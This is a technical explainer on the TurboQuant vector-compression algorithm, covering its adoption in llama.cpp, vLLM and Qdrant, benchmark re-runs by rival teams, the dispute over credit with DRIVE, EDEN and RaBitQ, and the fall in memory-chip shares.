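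llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, took only part of the idea. On 1 April 2026, the project accepted a change by its founder, ggerganov (2026), in *llama : rotate activations for better quantization*. The program now applies a Hadamard transform to queries, keys and values, stores the rotated keys and values, and rotates the output of attention back. It then rounds them with the block formats it already had, not with TurboQuant's codebook. The founder called this "a very simple interpretation" of the idea and wanted to raise the baseline before an expected flood of AI-written TurboQuant contributions arrived.

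A separate proposal by elusznik, *ggml : add CPU TurboQuant KV cache types*, would have added 3-bit and 4-bit TurboQuant formats for ordinary processors, but it was still open in April. Many llama.cpp users therefore benefit from rotation without running the full algorithm.

On Apple computers, TurboQuant runs through an extension of vLLM that uses MLX, Apple's machine learning library, and custom code for Apple's graphics processors. vLLM's *TurboQuant KV Cache Compression* lists a 2.56-fold reduction in cache size for the default setting, which uses 8-bit keys and 3-bit values. With 4-bit keys, the reduction is 3.76-fold, but quality drops mildly. With 2 bits for both, the model got stuck repeating the same word. The extension bypasses MLX's own cache, so it doesn't show that Apple has adopted the algorithm.

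This extension rounds keys in ordinary blocks and uses the Lloyd-Max codebook for values. vLLM's main version does the reverse. Both are called TurboQuant and both rotate the keys first, but a user who switches between them gets a different algorithm.

### Whether Gemini uses it

Google does not appear to have said publicly that Gemini runs TurboQuant. In the March post, Zandieh and Mirrokni mentioned Gemini only as a possible use. TechInformed noted that Google had published no plan to use TurboQuant in products.

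Nikhil Cherian, who directs supply chain infrastructure at Google Cloud, later came closer to such a statement in a talk at the SEMICON Taiwan trade fair in September 2026. The programme entry, *Squeezing the Silicon*, says that Google "is deploying" a combination of hardware and software to overcome memory limits, and it lists TurboQuant among the technologies covered. It mentions Gemini only as an example of a model that needs a lot of memory for its weights. TrendForce reported from the talk that Google developed TurboQuant, but not that any product uses it.

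The wording suggests that Google may be using TurboQuant somewhere, but a trade fair's list of topics is weak evidence of which models use it. The entry also repeats the claims of sixfold compression and an eightfold speedup with "0.0% accuracy loss", but it describes the change as 32 bits to 3, which would be almost 11-fold compression. A description of a system in daily use would probably have given the actual bit-width and the format it replaced.

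## Tests on vector search

Zandieh and Mirrokni also tested TurboQuant on vector search, and outside researchers have since repeated the tests. Several databases now compress their vectors with TurboQuant or with RaBitQ, an earlier method that also applies a random rotation to vectors before rounding them.

### How compressed search works

A neural network turns each document, image or product into a vector called an embedding, and similar items get similar vectors. To answer a query, the system embeds the query too and looks for the stored vectors closest to it, usually those with the largest inner products.

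An OpenAI embedding with 1,536 coordinates takes 6,144 bytes at 32 bits per coordinate, so a billion of them need about 6 TB of memory. A database can instead keep compressed vectors in memory, use them to make a shortlist, and then compare the query with the shortlisted originals on disk. Ivan Pleshkov, an engineer at the database company Qdrant, told Mellor that better quantization leaves fewer candidates to check in this second step (*Qdrant and TurboQuant compression*, 2026).

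The established way to compress such vectors is product quantization, which splits each vector into short pieces and learns a codebook for each piece. The k-means algorithm finds the codebook entries much as the Lloyd-Max method does, but from sample data instead of a known distribution. In Google's 4-bit tests, each piece had two coordinates and each codebook had 256 entries, so a vector of 1,536 coordinates was stored as 768 indices of 8 bits each. At search time, the system multiplies each piece of the query by all 256 entries in its codebook once and keeps the results in tables. It can then score a stored vector by adding up 768 numbers from the tables.

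A trained codebook can fit patterns in the data, but it must learn from a sample before the system can encode anything. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), training took 493 of the 634 seconds on a collection with 1,024 coordinates per vector. If later data differ from the sample, for instance because a shop starts selling a new kind of product, the codebook fits them less well. Retraining it requires encoding every stored vector again.

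TurboQuant avoids this training, so it suits collections that keep growing. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, adds more than 10 billion vectors a day to its search system, according to *UBASE* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### Google's experiment

Zandieh and Mirrokni used three sets of 100,000 vectors. Two contained OpenAI embeddings of entries from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The embeddings had 1,536 coordinates in one set and 3,072 in the other. The third set contained GloVe word vectors with 200 coordinates. The researchers ran 1,000 queries on each OpenAI set and 10,000 on the GloVe set.

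The tests measured recall, which is how often the true best match was among the top k results. For example, if the best match was among the top eight for 950 of 1,000 queries, recall at k = 8 would be 95%. TurboQuant had higher recall than product quantization and RaBitQ in every test, but the paper shows the results only as graphs and doesn't specify which version of TurboQuant produced them.

Product quantization had one advantage in this test because it learned its codebooks from the same vectors it then had to find. Zandieh and Mirrokni also argued that RaBitQ uses more bits than its nominal bit-width. In the *Vectorium and kANNolo* tests, RaBitQ needed 8 bytes more per vector than product quantization. Those 8 bytes add about 1% to the size of a vector with 1,536 coordinates at 4 bits each, but 16% to one with 200 coordinates at 2 bits each.

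The differences in speed were far larger. The table gives the seconds each method took to quantize 100,000 vectors at 4 bits per coordinate.

| Method | 200 coordinates | 1,536 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quantization | 37.04 | 239.75 | 494.42 |
| RaBitQ | 597.25 | 2,267.59 | 3,957.19 |
| TurboQuant | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |

At 1,536 coordinates, TurboQuant was about 180,000 times as fast as product quantization and 1.7 million times as fast as RaBitQ. Zandieh and Mirrokni still claim in the abstract of the conference version that TurboQuant reduces indexing time to "virtually zero".

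### The hardware behind the times

TurboQuant ran on an Nvidia A100 graphics chip, while RaBitQ ran on an ordinary processor because, according to the paper, it had no fully vectorized implementation and so couldn't use a graphics chip. The paper doesn't mention how many processor cores RaBitQ had. For product quantization, it gives no hardware details beyond a general statement that all experiments used one A100.

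RaBitQ's developers object that the TurboQuant team hid how unequal the test was in its paper. In *Revisiting RaBitQ and TurboQuant* (April 2026), Gao, Gou and colleagues wrote that the team had translated RaBitQ from C++ into Python, which is usually much slower, and run it on a single core. They quote an email in which Majid Daliri, the TurboQuant paper's second author, confirmed that "we were using a single-core CPU instance" with multiprocessing disabled, and said this explained why RaBitQ was so much slower.

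The email shows that the RaBitQ times measure a slow program running on one core, so they are almost useless for judging the algorithm. The TurboQuant team could not have used the graphics-chip version of RaBitQ that Gao and colleagues cite, because it dates from 2026, after the preprint. But a multi-core run of the C++ code would have been a fairer test.

TurboQuant's own times are also doubtful, because they are too short for the algorithm the paper describes. Rotating 100,000 vectors of 3,072 coordinates with a full matrix takes about 1.9 trillion operations. An A100 can do at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the rotation alone would take at least 6 milliseconds. The paper reports 2.1 milliseconds for the whole job. The team may have used the faster Hadamard transform, or may have stopped timing too early, which is an easy mistake because a program that sends work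 to a graphics chip continues without waiting for the result.

### What the re-runs found

Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with code that the TurboQuant team had posted on OpenReview, the conference's review site. That code included the quantizer and a test script for the OpenAI embeddings, and they wrote a short script to test the same quantizer on GloVe. They ran RaBitQ's C++ library on a 48-core server and a separate version of RaBitQ on the same type of A100 GPU as TurboQuant.

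On the A100, RaBitQ quantized the vectors 1.2 times as fast as TurboQuant at 200 coordinates and 1.8 times as fast at 1,536 and 3,072. RaBitQ was faster still with a faster rotation and a simplified search for the best scaling. Even on the 48-core server, this version's time was of the same order of magnitude as TurboQuant's on the A100.

The team could not reproduce TurboQuant's published times. On the hardware named in the paper, the released code was up to about 100 times slower than reported. Even at that speed, it would take only about a fifth of a second for the largest vectors, compared with minutes for product quantization. By these measurements, TurboQuant is still faster than methods that need training, but not faster than RaBitQ.

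To measure recall, Gao and colleagues ran each setting ten times with different random rotations and averaged the results. RaBitQ found the best match more often than either version of TurboQuant on all three datasets, at both 2 and 4 bits. The lead was largest at 2 bits and shrank as k grew, because all methods approached perfect recall. RaBitQ's recall in Google's paper was more than one standard deviation below that in the re-run. Gao and colleagues couldn't determine why, since the paper doesn't explain how variation between runs was handled.

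TurboQuant-MSE also had higher recall than TurboQuant-prod in every setting, although TurboQuant-prod is the version designed for inner products. QJL corrects a uniform shrinkage of the estimated inner products, but a search doesn't need this correction because the shrinkage leaves the ranking unchanged. QJL also adds noise, which can change the ranking. For vectors of length 1 with 1,536 coordinates, the typical random error at 2 bits is at most about 0.008 with TurboQuant-MSE and 0.019 with TurboQuant-prod. If the best match leads the runner-up by 0.01, TurboQuant-prod will confuse the two much more often.

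Ben-Basat and colleagues, who developed EDEN, also ran the nearest-neighbour test with TurboQuant's code. On GloVe and the OpenAI embeddings, at both 2 and 4 bits, the unbiased version of EDEN had higher recall than TurboQuant-prod, which is the weaker version of TurboQuant for search. EDEN rounds coordinates in the same way as TurboQuant-MSE and differs only in how it scales the result, so much of its advantage probably comes from not using a bit for QJL. The team did not compare running times but expected them to be very similar.

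Both re-runs come from developers of competing methods, who have an interest in the outcome. But Gao and colleagues have published their code, so others can check the result. Neither team measured search speed, and Gao and colleagues explain that the released TurboQuant code has no efficient search program to test.

Neither re-run included product quantization, so the claim that TurboQuant has higher recall than that method still depends on Google's graphs. The *Vectorium and kANNolo* tests offer indirect evidence by comparing RaBitQ with product quantization at nearly equal size. At the lowest bit-width, product quantization was 29.5 points more accurate on embeddings with 128 coordinates and 1.9 points more accurate with 768, but RaBitQ was 2.3 points more accurate with 1,024. TurboQuant's errors also shrink as the number of coordinates grows, so it probably also does best on long embeddings.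 With the largest codes, RaBitQ searched 3.6 to 10.8 times as fast as product quantization.

### The same comparison on a language model's cache

Gao and colleagues also compared RaBitQ with TurboQuant-MSE on the key-value cache. Here the released code could not run because it needed an unpublished package and contained several bugs. For example, it never created the quantizer for the values. They repaired the code and used the same cache software for both methods, so that only the quantizer differed.

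In each key, 32 outlier channels got one bit more than the other 96, as in Google's 2.5-bit example, but here the totals of 2.5 and 3.5 bits include the stored lengths. Values got 2 bits in every test. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The needle test covered 15 text lengths in the same range as Google's, with the needle at ten depths.

| Keys | Needle score | LongBench-E average |
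|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 0.987 | 50.39 |
| RaBitQ, 3.5 bits | 0.977 | Close to uncompressed |
| TurboQuant-MSE, 3.5 bits | 0.962 | Close to uncompressed |
| RaBitQ, 2.5 bits | 0.951 | 48.64 |
| TurboQuant-MSE, 2.5 bits | 0.709 | 47.78 |

The two methods are nearly equal at 3.5 bits. At 2.5 bits, TurboQuant did much worse on the needle test, mainly in long texts. Its average score was 0.898 up to 32,000 tokens and 0.615 beyond that. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the placement of the centroids. Shrinkage may also contribute, because it reduces the needle's lead over the other tokens, which matters more in longer texts. If so, the length correction in vLLM's version should help.

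TurboQuant's loss of 2.6 points on LongBench-E is also several times the loss in Google's paper at the same nominal bit-width. The 2-bit values could explain part of the difference, since the paper doesn't describe giving values fewer bits than keys.

### How Qdrant changed TurboQuant

Qdrant added TurboQuant to version 1.18 of its vector database, with settings from 1 to 4 bits per coordinate. Its developers left out QJL, partly because QJL needs one of the two vectors in a comparison at full precision, and the database must compare stored vectors with one another to build its index. The index is a graph that links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query.

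To remove the shrinkage without QJL, the developers borrowed a length correction from RaBitQ, similar to the one in vLLM. They also had to account for the fact that in many real embeddings, a few directions contain most of the variation, so the rotated coordinates don't all follow the expected distribution. The database takes a random sample from each batch of stored data and uses it to shift and stretch every coordinate so that the tails of its distribution line up with the outermost centroids. This takes a few seconds per batch and adds no work to each vector comparison at search time. The codebook stays fixed, but the method now needs a sample of the data, which the original algorithm was designed to avoid.

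Qdrant tested its implementation of TurboQuant on ten sets of embeddings. It compared the method mainly with its database's two older ones, scalar quantization (8-bit rounding) and binary quantization (1 or 2 bits). The averages below give each dataset equal weight.

| Method | Reduction from 32 bits | Average recall | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | None | 95.4% | 91.7–99.7% |
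| Scalar quantization | 4× | 92.9% | 88.4–97.9% |
| TurboQuant, 4 bits | 8× | 93.2% | 90.2–97.4% |
| TurboQuant, 2 bits | 16× | 85.6% | 81.7–92.0% |
| Binary quantization, 2 bits | 16× | 70.5% | 59.5–78.1% |
| TurboQuant, 1 bit | 32× | 73.5% | 63.0–85.4% |
| Binary quantization, 1 bit, with 8-bit query | 32× | 69.4% | 58.0–79.1% |

Uncompressed vectors don't reach 100% because the graph search itself misses some neighbours. At 4 bits, TurboQuant matched scalar quantization with half the memory. The tests don't include RaBitQ or product quantization, and they don't separate the improvement due to TurboQuant's codebook from that due to the additions. At 1 bit, the database computes inner products with RaBitQ's method.

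Search in Qdrant runs on ordinary processors, where looking up centroids can be slow. Elastic, the company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, found its own quantizer 10 to 40 times as fast as TurboQuant on an Apple M2 Max. Elastic's quantizer uses evenly spaced levels, which suit processors better than a lookup table. Elastic is a competitor, however, and the gap depends on how well the TurboQuant code is optimized. Qdrant's developers store the centroids as 8-bit integers in a table small enough for the processor to search in one instruction. Qdrant reports in its release notes that TurboQuant is about as fast as scalar quantization and slower than binary quantization.

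### Systems built on RaBitQ

ByteDance's search system, UBASE, uses a variant of RaBitQ. UBASE's largest collection has 1.17 trillion vectors of 2,048 coordinates and takes up 5.1 petabytes. As in Qdrant, the hard part is building the graph. Standard RaBitQ compares a compressed vector with an uncompressed query, so the system would have to keep full-precision copies while it links stored vectors to one another. Building the index for one UBASE customer required a peak of 27 TB of memory, but only 13.8 TB was available.

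Tian and colleagues therefore changed the formula so that both vectors can be compressed. They use 5 bits per coordinate to build the graph and report losing less than one percentage point of recall. On a million vectors with 960 coordinates, their method cut peak memory from 3.75 GB to 0.75 GB and building time from 587 to 237 seconds. Quantization took 43 of those 237 seconds and building the graph took the rest, so even TurboQuant's published speed would not bring the building time close to zero.

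Zvec (2026), another vector database, also uses RaBitQ, both with a graph index and with an index that groups vectors into clusters. These choices show that RaBitQ works in large systems, but not that its users tried TurboQuant and rejected it. Tian and colleagues compared UBASE with Elasticsearch and two other databases, and compared its index building with standard methods that use full-precision vectors.

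## Earlier algorithms and the dispute over credit

The re-runs on vector search came from the developers of EDEN and RaBitQ, two earlier methods that also rotate vectors and then round them. Both groups say the TurboQuant team claimed too much credit. Their complaints involve three questions that are easy to confuse: what was new in TurboQuant, whether its paper described earlier work fairly, and whether the method works.

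### DRIVE and EDEN

DRIVE and EDEN come from federated learning, in which many computers train one model without sharing their data. Each computer calculates a change to the model and sends it to a server as a long vector. The server then averages the vectors. Compressing the vectors reduces network traffic.

Shay Vargaftik, Ran Ben-Basat and four colleagues presented DRIVE at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. It rotates a vector at random and sends the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale factor for the whole vector. The same six researchers extended the method to any number of bits in *EDEN* (2021), which appeared at the ICML conference in 2022. EDEN rounds the rotated coordinates to a Lloyd-Max codebook, as TurboQuant does. The paper also covers lost network packets and shorter codes for common values. Intel's federated learning software, OpenFL, has included EDEN since 2022.

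Unbiased estimates matter a great deal in this setting because their errors tend to cancel when the server averages them. Suppose 100 computers send the same vector of length 1, using 1 bit per number. If the server restores the vectors with the plain 1-bit codebook, their mean is about 36% too short, and its squared error stays at about 0.13 even if more computers take part. DRIVE's unbiased scale raises the squared error of each restored vector from 0.36 to 0.57, but reduces that of the mean to 0.006.

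The errors cancel because each computer uses its own rotation, whereas TurboQuant uses one rotation for all vectors. *EDEN* lists a shared rotation as future work, because the receiver would no longer have to reverse each computer's rotation separately.

### RaBitQ

Jianyang Gao and Cheng Long of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore designed RaBitQ for vector search. They submitted the paper to SIGMOD, a database conference, in October 2023 and released it with the code in May 2024. The original version uses 1 bit per coordinate. *RaBitQ-SSD* (2026) explains that this version subtracts the centre of the vector's cluster, scales the difference to length 1, rotates it at random and keeps only the signs of its coordinates. Each coordinate becomes +1/√d or −1/√d, where d is the number of coordinates.

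RaBitQ also gives an error range for every inner product it estimates. A search can skip a stored vector if even the most favourable value in that range would put the vector too far from the query.

Gao, Gou and colleagues released a version that uses several bits per coordinate in September 2024. Its levels are evenly spaced (at 2 bits, they are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5). Before rounding, the algorithm scales the vector by the factor that keeps the rounded vector's direction as close as possible to the original.

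Take the rotated vector (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5), which has length 1:

- With t below 1.43, every coordinate rounds to ±0.5. The cosine of the angle between the original and the rounded vector is 0.90.
- With t between 1.43 and 2, the result is (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the cosine is 0.92.
- With t between 2 and 10, the result is (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, 1.5) and the cosine is 0.98.
- With t above 10, every coordinate rounds to ±1.5 and the cosine is 0.90 again.

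The algorithm therefore picks the third option and stores the positions 3, 2, 0 and 3. Even spacing lets the system compare the vector with a query without a codebook lookup. It multiplies the rotated query by these integers, then subtracts 1.5 times the sum of the query's coordinates. It can also read only the first bit of each position for a rough estimate and fetch the rest if the vector looks promising.

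Trying every useful t takes time, so one of the newer versions uses a single typical t for all vectors. This gives RaBitQ a fixed codebook much like TurboQuant's, but with evenly spaced values. For normally distributed numbers, the best evenly spaced codebook has a squared error 8% higher than Lloyd-Max at 3 bits and 22% higher at 4 bits. Choosing t separately for each vector removes part of this extra error.

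### The steps side by side

| | DRIVE and EDEN | RaBitQ | TurboQuant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First release | 2021 | May 2024 | April 2025 |
| Designed for | Averaging model updates | Vector search | Key-value cache and vector search |
| Rotation | Random, or Hadamard for speed | Random, or Hadamard for speed | Random, or Hadamard for speed |
| Codebook | Lloyd-Max | Signs at 1 bit, evenly spaced levels above | Lloyd-Max |
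| Rescaling after rounding | Separate factor for each vector | Separate factor for each vector | None |
| Unbiased inner products | Through the rescaling factor | Through the rescaling factor | Through an extra QJL bit |

At 1 bit, DRIVE, RaBitQ and TurboQuant-MSE are almost the same. All three store the signs of the rotated coordinates, although RaBitQ subtracts a centre first, and they differ mainly in how they scale the result. With more bits, TurboQuant-MSE shares its codebook with EDEN but not with RaBitQ.

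### TurboQuant-MSE as EDEN with a fixed scale

In their April 2026 note, Ben-Basat and colleagues show that TurboQuant-MSE is a special case of EDEN. Let z be the rotated vector and q the vector of centroids nearest to its coordinates, in the same units. Both methods restore the vector by multiplying q by a number S and reversing the rotation. TurboQuant-MSE always uses S = 1. EDEN calculates S for each vector, with one formula for the smallest squared error and another for unbiased estimates:

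S (smallest error) = ⟨z, q⟩ / ‖q‖²

S (unbiased) = ‖z‖² / ⟨z, q⟩

The 1-bit codebook for four coordinates is ±0.399. For the vector (0.7, 0.1, −0.5, 0.5), q is therefore (0.399, 0.399, −0.399, 0.399), and the three scales give these results:

| Method | S | Squared error | Inner product with the original (correct value: 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurboQuant-MSE | 1 | 0.200 | 0.72 |
| EDEN, smallest error | 1.13 | 0.190 | 0.81 |
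| EDEN, unbiased | 1.39 | 0.235 | 1.00 |

RaBitQ uses the same two scales as EDEN. Gao and colleagues write them in terms of the cosine between the original and the rounded vector, but expanding the cosine gives EDEN's formulas. vLLM's length correction, which stretches the restored vector to the original vector's length, would use S = 1.25 here, between EDEN's two values.

Choosing S to minimize the error helps little at the size of an attention head. At 128 dimensions, Ben-Basat and colleagues measured a squared error 0.13% lower than TurboQuant-MSE's at 1 bit, 0.68% lower at 2 bits, 1.48% lower at 3 bits and 2.25% lower at 4 bits. Adding about 0.016 bits per coordinate would reduce the error as much as the largest of these gains. In high dimensions, ⟨z, q⟩ and ‖q‖² are nearly equal for every vector, so the best S is close to 1.

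### Why unbiased EDEN beats TurboQuant-prod

EDEN's other scale makes a much bigger difference, because it removes the bias without using up a bit. With a full random rotation, rounding errors at right angles to the original vector cancel on average, so the scale only has to correct the shrinkage along that vector. The part of q parallel to z is z multiplied by ⟨z, q⟩/‖z‖², and multiplying this part by the unbiased scale S gives exactly z.

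The system can store the vector's length multiplied by S instead of the length alone, so the correction takes no extra space. TurboQuant-prod also has to store the length of the residual.

The table gives the expected squared error of an inner product, multiplied by d, for a query of length 1 at right angles to the stored vector. Ben-Basat and colleagues report the EDEN value for 1 bit. The other EDEN values are TurboQuant-MSE's mean squared error divided by 1 minus that error, a formula that is accurate in high dimensions.

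| Bits | TurboQuant-prod | Unbiased EDEN |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.0096 |

EDEN has a smaller error at 2 bits than TurboQuant-prod has at 3, and a smaller error at 3 bits than TurboQuant-prod has at 4. Ben-Basat and colleagues found the same in their experiments. They also point out that DRIVE would have been a better choice than QJL for the residual, since QJL's error is 2.75 times as large. QJL with perpendicular rows comes close to DRIVE's error because it also stores the signs of a rotated vector.

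Removing the bias this way reduces accuracy only slightly at higher bit-widths. At 3 bits, unbiased EDEN's error in the table is 0.036, compared with 0.033 for TurboQuant-MSE, which remains biased. When Ben-Basat and colleagues repeated the paper's tests on text embeddings with the TurboQuant team's code, unbiased EDEN estimated inner products more accurately than either version of TurboQuant. Their note has no tests on language models, so it doesn't show how much the better scale would help a cache.

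### What was new in TurboQuant

Most of TurboQuant-MSE was already public by 2022. DRIVE derives the Beta distribution of the rotated coordinates and shows that it approaches a normal distribution. EDEN gives the Lloyd-Max centroids as 0.798 for 1 bit and 0.453 and 1.510 for 2 bits, the same values as in the TurboQuant paper. Both earlier papers also suggest the Hadamard transform as a faster rotation. DRIVE's analysis of 1-bit rounding is more precise than TurboQuant's because it gives the exact mean squared error, (1 − 2/π)(1 − 1/d).

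Adding a QJL bit to Lloyd-Max rounding does seem to be new, though QJL itself is older. The lower limit with an explicit constant also seems new, although Ann and colleagues found a flaw in its proof. Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag had already proved in 2017 how the number of bits must grow with the required accuracy of inner products, but only up to an unspecified constant factor.

TurboQuant also applied this kind of quantizer to the key-value cache, and Ben-Basat and colleagues count its range of applications as a contribution. *RaanA* (2025), released in the same month as TurboQuant, took a similar step by using RaBitQ to compress trained models.

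Credit for the methods now in use therefore belongs largely to earlier work. vLLM and Qdrant adopted the rotation and the Lloyd-Max codebook, which EDEN already had, but left out the QJL bit, which TurboQuant had added. They also put back a rescaling step that TurboQuant lacks.

RaBitQ's claim to have come first is also limited. Gao calls it the first work in the same problem setting to combine random rotation with vector quantization and prove optimal guarantees. DRIVE and EDEN combined rotation and quantization about three years earlier, but for a different purpose and with different guarantees. Ben-Basat and colleagues told the RaBitQ team about this earlier work. In a footnote to their April 2026 note, Gao and colleagues acknowledged both papers and said they had only recently become aware of them.

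### The RaBitQ team's complaints

The TurboQuant team, by contrast, was familiar with RaBitQ before releasing its paper. According to Gao, Majid Daliri wrote to the RaBitQ developers in January 2025 for help with a Python translation of their code, and described the steps and errors in detail. The TurboQuant preprint came out three months later.

Gao makes three complaints about it. The first is that the paper calls RaBitQ a grid-based form of product quantization and doesn't mention its random rotation. "Grid-based" fairly describes RaBitQ's evenly spaced levels, but ordinary product quantization learns its codebooks from data. A reader would therefore conclude that RaBitQ works quite differently from TurboQuant, although both begin with a random rotation.

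The second complaint is that the paper calls RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal, likely due to loose analysis". The third is that the speed test on vector search used unequal hardware.

Gao's account of what followed runs over almost a year:

- **May 2025:** The RaBitQ team discussed the theory and the speed test with Daliri by email. Daliri said he had informed his co-authors, but stopped replying when the team asked for corrections.
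- **September 2025:** The TurboQuant team submitted the paper to ICLR with the same description of RaBitQ.
- **November 2025:** Gao's team discovered the submission and wrote to the conference's programme chairs, who did not respond.
- **January 2026:** ICLR accepted the paper.
- **March 2026:** After Google's post, Gao's team emailed all the TurboQuant authors. It also commented on OpenReview and sent a formal complaint with evidence to the conference's general, programme, and code and ethics chairs.

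Gao published this account on DEV Community, a site for programmers, on 31 March 2026. The longer technical note by Gao and colleagues followed in April.

### The replies from the TurboQuant team

Amir Zandieh, the paper's first author, answered the March emails. According to Gao, he agreed to address the theory and the speed test, but only after the conference. He declined to add a discussion of the similarity between the methods. The team said that random rotation had become a standard technique and that they couldn't cite every method that used it.

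Daliri then posted a public reply on OpenReview. Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*, an article from an AI news outlet, summarizes its four points:

1. TurboQuant does not build on RaBitQ. Random rotation is older than RaBitQ, and the new part of TurboQuant is the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and the optimal rounding that follows from it.
2. RaBitQ's main theorem hides a constant factor that could make the error grow exponentially, which is why the team called it suboptimal. A closer reading of the appendix shows a strict bound, so the team will correct the paper.
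3. Speed is not central to TurboQuant's contribution, which concerns the trade-off between compression and quality.
4. One of the authors had been in contact with the RaBitQ team before the preprint, and the critics raised the issues only after TurboQuant had attracted wide attention.

Daliri is right that random rotation is older than RaBitQ, so his reply is a reasonable answer to RaBitQ's developers. But it is weak as a claim of originality, because the parts he presents as new, the Beta distribution and the optimal rounding, had already appeared in DRIVE and EDEN. None of the four points, as Machine Heart reports them, deals with EDEN.

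The point about speed doesn't explain why the paper included the comparison at all, or why its abstract still advertises near-instant indexing.

The fourth point is true of the public criticism, but the private objections came earlier. Gao quotes an email from May 2025, ten months before Google's post, in which Daliri explains the slow RaBitQ times.

### The disagreement about theory

The two papers prove different kinds of guarantee. TurboQuant's theorem limits the average squared error of an inner product. RaBitQ's limits how often the error exceeds a chosen size. To keep the error of an inner product between vectors of length 1 below ε, except with probability δ, RaBitQ needs

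b = Θ( log( log(1/δ) / (d · ε²) ) )

bits per coordinate. The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow at the same rate, up to a constant factor. Alon and Klartag proved that no method can achieve a slower rate, over a wide range of ε and δ. Ann and colleagues, who belong to neither side, list the same formula as RaBitQ's established guarantee.

The average squared error also limits how often large errors occur. By Chebyshev's inequality, an error with mean zero and variance σ² exceeds ε with probability at most σ²/ε². Under this bound, b must grow with log(1/δ) for TurboQuant-prod, whereas RaBitQ's formula contains only log log(1/δ).

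The difference matters when a search compares a query with millions of vectors, because even rare errors will then occur. Suppose the permitted failure probability δ falls from one in 100 to one in a million, and each extra bit per coordinate cuts the squared error to a quarter. By Chebyshev's inequality, the variance must be 10,000 times smaller, which takes about 6.6 more bits per coordinate. In RaBitQ's formula, log(1/δ) only triples, so 0.8 more bits are enough.

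This is a gap in what the TurboQuant paper proves, and the algorithm probably performs better than the paper guarantees. Chebyshev's inequality assumes almost nothing about the errors, so it usually overstates how often large ones occur. Later proofs by Ann and colleagues and in *IVF-TQ* fill part of the gap.

Daliri's remark about a hidden constant probably refers to the Θ. If a method needed twice as many bits as the ideal formula, the Θ would still hold, but an error of 1/4^b would become 1/2^b. At 4 bits, the error would be 1/16 instead of 1/256. The objection therefore has some merit if one reads only the theorem. But Daliri concedes that the appendix rules this out, so both sides now agree that "suboptimal" was wrong.

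TurboQuant's theorem has the advantage of explicit constants, which an engineer can use to calculate an expected error at 3 or 4 bits. A formula with a Θ omits those constants, so it doesn't allow this calculation.

### What the conference did

According to Gao, an ICLR reviewer noticed, independently of the RaBitQ team, that RaBitQ and its variants resemble TurboQuant in using random projection, and asked for a fuller discussion. In the final version, the TurboQuant team instead moved its description of RaBitQ from the main text to the appendix and kept the remark about suboptimal guarantees. Machine Heart reports that a reviewer who had given the paper a high score later expressed strong dissatisfaction with this.

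ICLR kept the TurboQuant paper in its programme. In late April 2026, the conference's page for the paper still had the original abstract, with no correction or notice of a complaint. ICLR doesn't appear to have announced any decision on the dispute since.

The paper did not describe RaBitQ fairly. The TurboQuant team has conceded the error about theory, and Daliri's email confirms that the speed test was unequal. The team defends not mentioning the rotation by saying the step is standard. A reviewer had asked for an explanation of how the two methods are related, which would have taken only a sentence or two.

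Gao also says the team created the unfair test deliberately. The emails show that the authors knew about the problems before they submitted the paper to ICLR, but they don't show a motive. Most of the correspondence is public only in excerpts Gao chose.

### Whether the method works

The dispute over credit has little bearing on how well a compressed cache performs. At 128 dimensions, the squared errors of TurboQuant-MSE and the smallest-error version of EDEN differ by at most 2.25%, so tests of one, including the independent tests at 4 bits, are good evidence about the other.

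The comparison with earlier algorithms weakens the case for TurboQuant-prod. EDEN and RaBitQ both give unbiased estimates with much less noise than TurboQuant-prod and need no more storage. On OpenAI embeddings with 1,536 coordinates, Gao and colleagues measured a smaller spread and a smaller maximum error for RaBitQ than for TurboQuant-prod at every setting above 1 bit. RaBitQ also did better than TurboQuant-MSE at vector search in the re-runs.

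Both names remain in use, and Nvidia's vector search library, cuVS, now includes RaBitQ. *GPU-Native Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search with IVF-RaBitQ* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at about 95% recall, IVF-RaBitQ answers three times as many queries per second as CAGRA, a leading graph-based method for graphics chips, and that it builds its index 14.7 times as fast on average.

Google released its own search library in November 2026, which *GINGER* (Mirrokni, 2026) describes as building on TurboQuant. The library's quantizer, Nested TurboQuant, stores one code that the search can read at low precision to find candidates and at high precision to rank them. RaBitQ's multi-bit codes have offered a similar choice of precision since 2024. The *GINGER* abstract credits TurboQuant for the advance in quantization and mentions neither RaBitQ nor EDEN.

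## The fall in memory shares and the comparison with DeepSeek

Investors began selling shares in memory companies on 25 March 2026, the day after Google's post and almost a week before Gao made the dispute over credit public. Newspapers blamed TurboQuant and compared the fall to that of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model and Nvidia's shares plunged. But other news also pushed the market down that week, and Micron's shares had been falling since before the announcement.

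### Share prices from 25 to 27 March

Google published its post on a Tuesday. In New York on Wednesday, Micron closed down 3.40% and SanDisk 3.50%, according to Financial News' *Only one-sixth the memory?* (2026). The Seoul stock exchange closes before New York opens, so Korean investors couldn't react to those falls until Thursday. Samsung Electronics then closed at 180,100 won and SK hynix at 933,000 won, Financial News reported that day. In Tokyo, the flash memory maker Kioxia dropped 6.4%, according to Schussler's Bloomberg report, *Google breakthrough spurs chip selloff despite analyst doubt*.

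The selling grew heavier in New York on Thursday. The table combines the Korean closes with the American ones from Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026).

| Company | Main products | Change on 26 March |
|---|---|---|
| SanDisk | Flash memory | −11.02% |
| Western Digital | Hard disks | −7.70% |
| AMD | Processors and AI chips | −7.49% |
| Micron | Memory, including HBM | −6.97% |
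| Intel | Processors | −6.53% |
| SK hynix | Memory, including HBM | −6.23% |
| TSMC | Chips made to order | −6.22% |
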